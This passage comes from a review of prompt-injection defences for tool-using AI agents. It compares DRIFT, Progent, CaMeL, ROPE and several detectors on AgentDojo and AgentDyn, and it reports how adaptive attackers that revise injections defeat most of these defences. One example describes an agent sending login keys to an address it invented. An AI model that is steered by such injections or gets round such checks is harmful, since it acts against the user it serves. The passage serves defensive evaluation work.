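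Using better models did not prevent the defences from reducing utility. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks undefended, 28.3% with DRIFT, 16.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. DRIFT and Progent each lowered its ASR from 0.9% to 0.2%, so an operator would have given up most of the agent's usefulness for a very small measured improvement in security. The effect on utility also varied between models in ways that are hard to predict. DRIFT cut GPT-5.1's utility from 61.7% to 1.7% but raised Qwen3-235B's from 23.3% to 36.7%.

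Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, which ended the task, so Li and colleagues added a system message telling them to complete everything without asking. The message makes automatic scoring possible, but it removes a safeguard that many real agents have, so cautious designs look worse than they would in practice. It also leaves no user approvals to count, a measure that Kolluri and colleagues proposed.

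AgentDyn and AgentDojo are also opposite extremes. An agent that only pays bills to saved payees may rarely need to replan, so its results might be closer to those on AgentDojo. AgentDyn has 60 tasks, so each one accounts for 1.7 percentage points. Its lead author also led the work on PIGuard and DRIFT. Neither performs well on AgentDyn, so bias in their favour is less of a worry, although DRIFT did best among the system designs with GPT-4o.

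### Letting the agent change its plan

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that shares an author with DRIFT, accepts that fixed plans are too brittle for general-purpose agents. It points out that a harmless error, such as a missing software component, can break such a plan. When an agent is debugging a program, nobody can list in advance which files it will have to read or change.

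An agent that revises its plan after reading a tool's output gives an attacker a chance to influence the revision. Xiang and colleagues therefore want any model that approves a revision to see only short, structured records and never the raw text. They would leave ambiguous cases to a person, such as whether to install a package that a troubleshooting page recommends. Progent doesn't meet this standard, because the model that updates its policy reads unrestricted tool output. DRIFT removes suspicious text first, but Xiang and colleagues think an adaptive attacker might still mislead its judge.

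Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, avoid approving plans altogether. Their defence lets the agent take any steps in any order and checks where the important values came from:

1. Once for each environment, a language model reads the tool definitions and lists the arguments that could cause harm, such as a payment's recipient. It gives each a default rule about where its value may come from, and people review the list.
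2. For each task, a model that sees the user's request, but no untrusted tool output, adjusts the rules. If the user says "follow Alice's email", values from Alice's messages become acceptable.
3. Before any call that changes something, a program checks each value against its rule. For a recipient, the rule usually requires the value to appear word for word in the request, in a message from a verified sender the user named, or in a protected field of the user's own records.

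Calls that only read data always go ahead, so the agent could open the inbox to find the bank's code. For the December bill, a rule could accept an account number from the user's record of past payments. The same rule would reject a number that appears only in the body of an unsigned invoice, even if the number is correct.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7% of tasks with an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.3%. The undefended agent completed 46.7%, DRIFT 18.3% and Progent 6.7%. In one task that shows why the results differ, the user asks the agent to send some login keys to Alice, whose address is in the inbox. ROPE completed this task. DRIFT blocked the agent from reading the keys because the call's arguments didn't match DRIFT's checklist. PFI, which replaces untrusted text with placeholders, hid Alice's address, so the planner invented one and sent the keys there.

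The guarantee does not prevent an injection from steering the agent towards the wrong value among those that the rule accepts, and some arguments, such as the wording of an email, have no restriction. The check also refuses a correct value that the agent calculated, such as half of a shared bill, if the figure does not appear in an accepted source.

For a new connector, someone also has to list the sensitive arguments, and the platform has to supply verified senders and identify the protected fields. ROPE assumes that tool definitions are honest, so it doesn't protect against a malicious MCP server.

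ROPE's results also differ between two papers with the same lead author. The AutoDojo study reports an ASR of 2.1% for ROPE on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, seven times the rate in the original paper, and a utility of 43.3%. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the ASR was 15.2%. These rates are still low for an agent that keeps most of its utility, but the original paper's description of "near-perfect security" is too generous.

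Two other defences also leave the agent free to replan. *AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a rule-based monitor that reached 48.3% utility on AgentDyn with no successful attacks. However, it was tested there only against the fixed template, and the comparison figures were copied from the AgentDyn paper. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system that checks each action before it runs, masks only the text it confirms as malicious and has the agent choose again. According to the paper, it had the best balance of security and utility on AgentDyn with three models, including the 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ROPE was compared with eleven defences but not with either of these, so it is unclear which of the three works best.

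### An attacker who adapts

Even a good AgentDyn score doesn't measure how well a defence works against an attacker who responds to it. AutoDojo uses an automated attacker that revises each injection over six rounds. The attacker isn't told which defence is running, and its only feedback is how often an attempt succeeded. Ma and colleagues ran it against ten defences in AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel applications, and against nine of them on AgentDyn.

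These are their results for GPT-4o-mini. Each ASR column gives the attack success rate under AgentDojo's fixed attack, then under the adaptive one. DataFilter is a language model trained to delete injected instructions from tool outputs, and Reminder is a sentence telling the agent not to obey injected instructions.

| Defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo ASR | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn ASR |
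|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% → 52.4% | 46.7% | 51.1% → 59.1% |
| *Prompting* | | | | |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% → 40.4% | 40.0% | 37.5% → 51.1% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% → 46.8% | 36.7% | 48.2% → 55.7% |
| *Detectors and filters* | | | | |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 63.2% | 54.2% → 49.4% | 41.7% | 45.9% → 53.8% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% → 28.0% | 25.0% | 6.6% → 14.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 47.4% | 7.2% → 15.4% | 1.7% | 8.2% → 19.1% |
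| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% → 33.4% | 41.7% | 21.4% → 36.6% |
| *System design* | | | | |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% → 7.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% → 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 18.3% | 3.6% → 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% → 4.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% → 2.9% |

On AgentDojo, PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones, even though the tools and tasks were the same. The adaptive attacker hardly affected Progent, but moving to AgentDyn cut its utility from 63.2% to 6.7%. Testing PIGuard only in new environments, or Progent only against new attacks, would miss the larger problem with each defence.

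The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could use whichever version works better, so the higher figure is the fairer estimate of the risk.

Progent's stability deserves some caution because Ma and colleagues describe their attack success rates for Progent and DRIFT as a lower bound. To save money, they developed the attacks with a cheaper model doing the policy and planning work, then measured them with GPT-4o in that role. DRIFT's resistance also depends on the agent's model. When the ROPE team applied AutoDojo to DRIFT on AgentDyn, the attack success rate with Qwen3-235B rose from 7.1% to 28.5%.

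CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, but the model completed far fewer tasks. CaMeL also sharply reduced newer models' utility on AgentDojo, from 77.2% to 52.6% with GPT-5.4-mini and from 89.5% to 38.6% with DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Progent lowered utility by 3.5 and 10.6 points, respectively, on these two models.

Detectors can also greatly reduce the utility of newer models that already resist the fixed attack. With no defence, DeepSeek-v4-Pro had an ASR below 10% under that attack. Adding PIGuard lowered the ASR to zero but also lowered utility from 89.5% to 54.4%, and the adaptive attacker still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

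### How much the user leaves open

The wording of the user's request also affects the risk. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. In a fully specified request, the user states the action and all its details, for example by asking the agent to change an address and giving the new one. "Pay the December bill" is param-open, because the amount and payee are in the bill. "Do everything on my to-do list" is action-open, because the agent has to find out from the list what to do.

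The adaptive attacker had these success rates against GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Fully specified | Param-open | Action-open |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |

Action-open tasks, in which outside content is supposed to determine the action, were the most vulnerable when the agent had no defence or used a filter. In these tasks, an attacker's text can look like ordinary task data, so a filter that searches for instructions has little to detect. Progent and DRIFT avoid the problem because their policies or plans for many of these tasks include only tools that read data. That probably also prevents them from doing much of what the user wanted.

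The pattern is plausible, but the action-open figures rest on 24 cases from four user tasks. It held in AgentDyn's GitHub and shopping suites but not in its daily life suite, where in every category more than 66% of attacks on the undefended agent succeeded. Assigning tasks to categories also takes judgement. The AutoDojo paper counts 12 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks as action-open, and the ROPE paper counts 8.

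ROPE's advantage in utility is clearest on param-open tasks. On AgentDyn, it completed an average of 44.2% of them across four models when there was no attack, compared with 24.2% for DRIFT, the best of the other defences with a low attack success rate. Action-open tasks were difficult with or without a defence, and three of the eight were not completed by any of the four models.

### Attackers with more knowledge and resources

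AutoDojo doesn't test specially trained models such as Meta SecAlign, and its attacker has a small budget. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave attackers far more computing power and, in some tests, knowledge of the defence. The attackers broke all 12 defences tested, which covered both prompt injection and jailbreaks. ASR was above 90% for most of them, although the majority were originally reported to have rates near zero. Against Meta SecAlign, ASR on AgentDojo rose from 2% to 96%, and against PIGuard, the most resistant of the four detectors, it reached 71%.

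These results show that a determined attacker can defeat a defence, but they don't measure how often an ordinary attacker will succeed. They cover prompting, trained models and detectors, but no system designs like CaMeL or Progent. Five of the paper's authors also worked on CaMeL, so an equally strong attack by another team on system designs would be especially useful.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks developed in one tool suite also worked in others and against 2026 frontier models. An operator therefore can't assume that a new connector is safe just because no attacker has practised on it.
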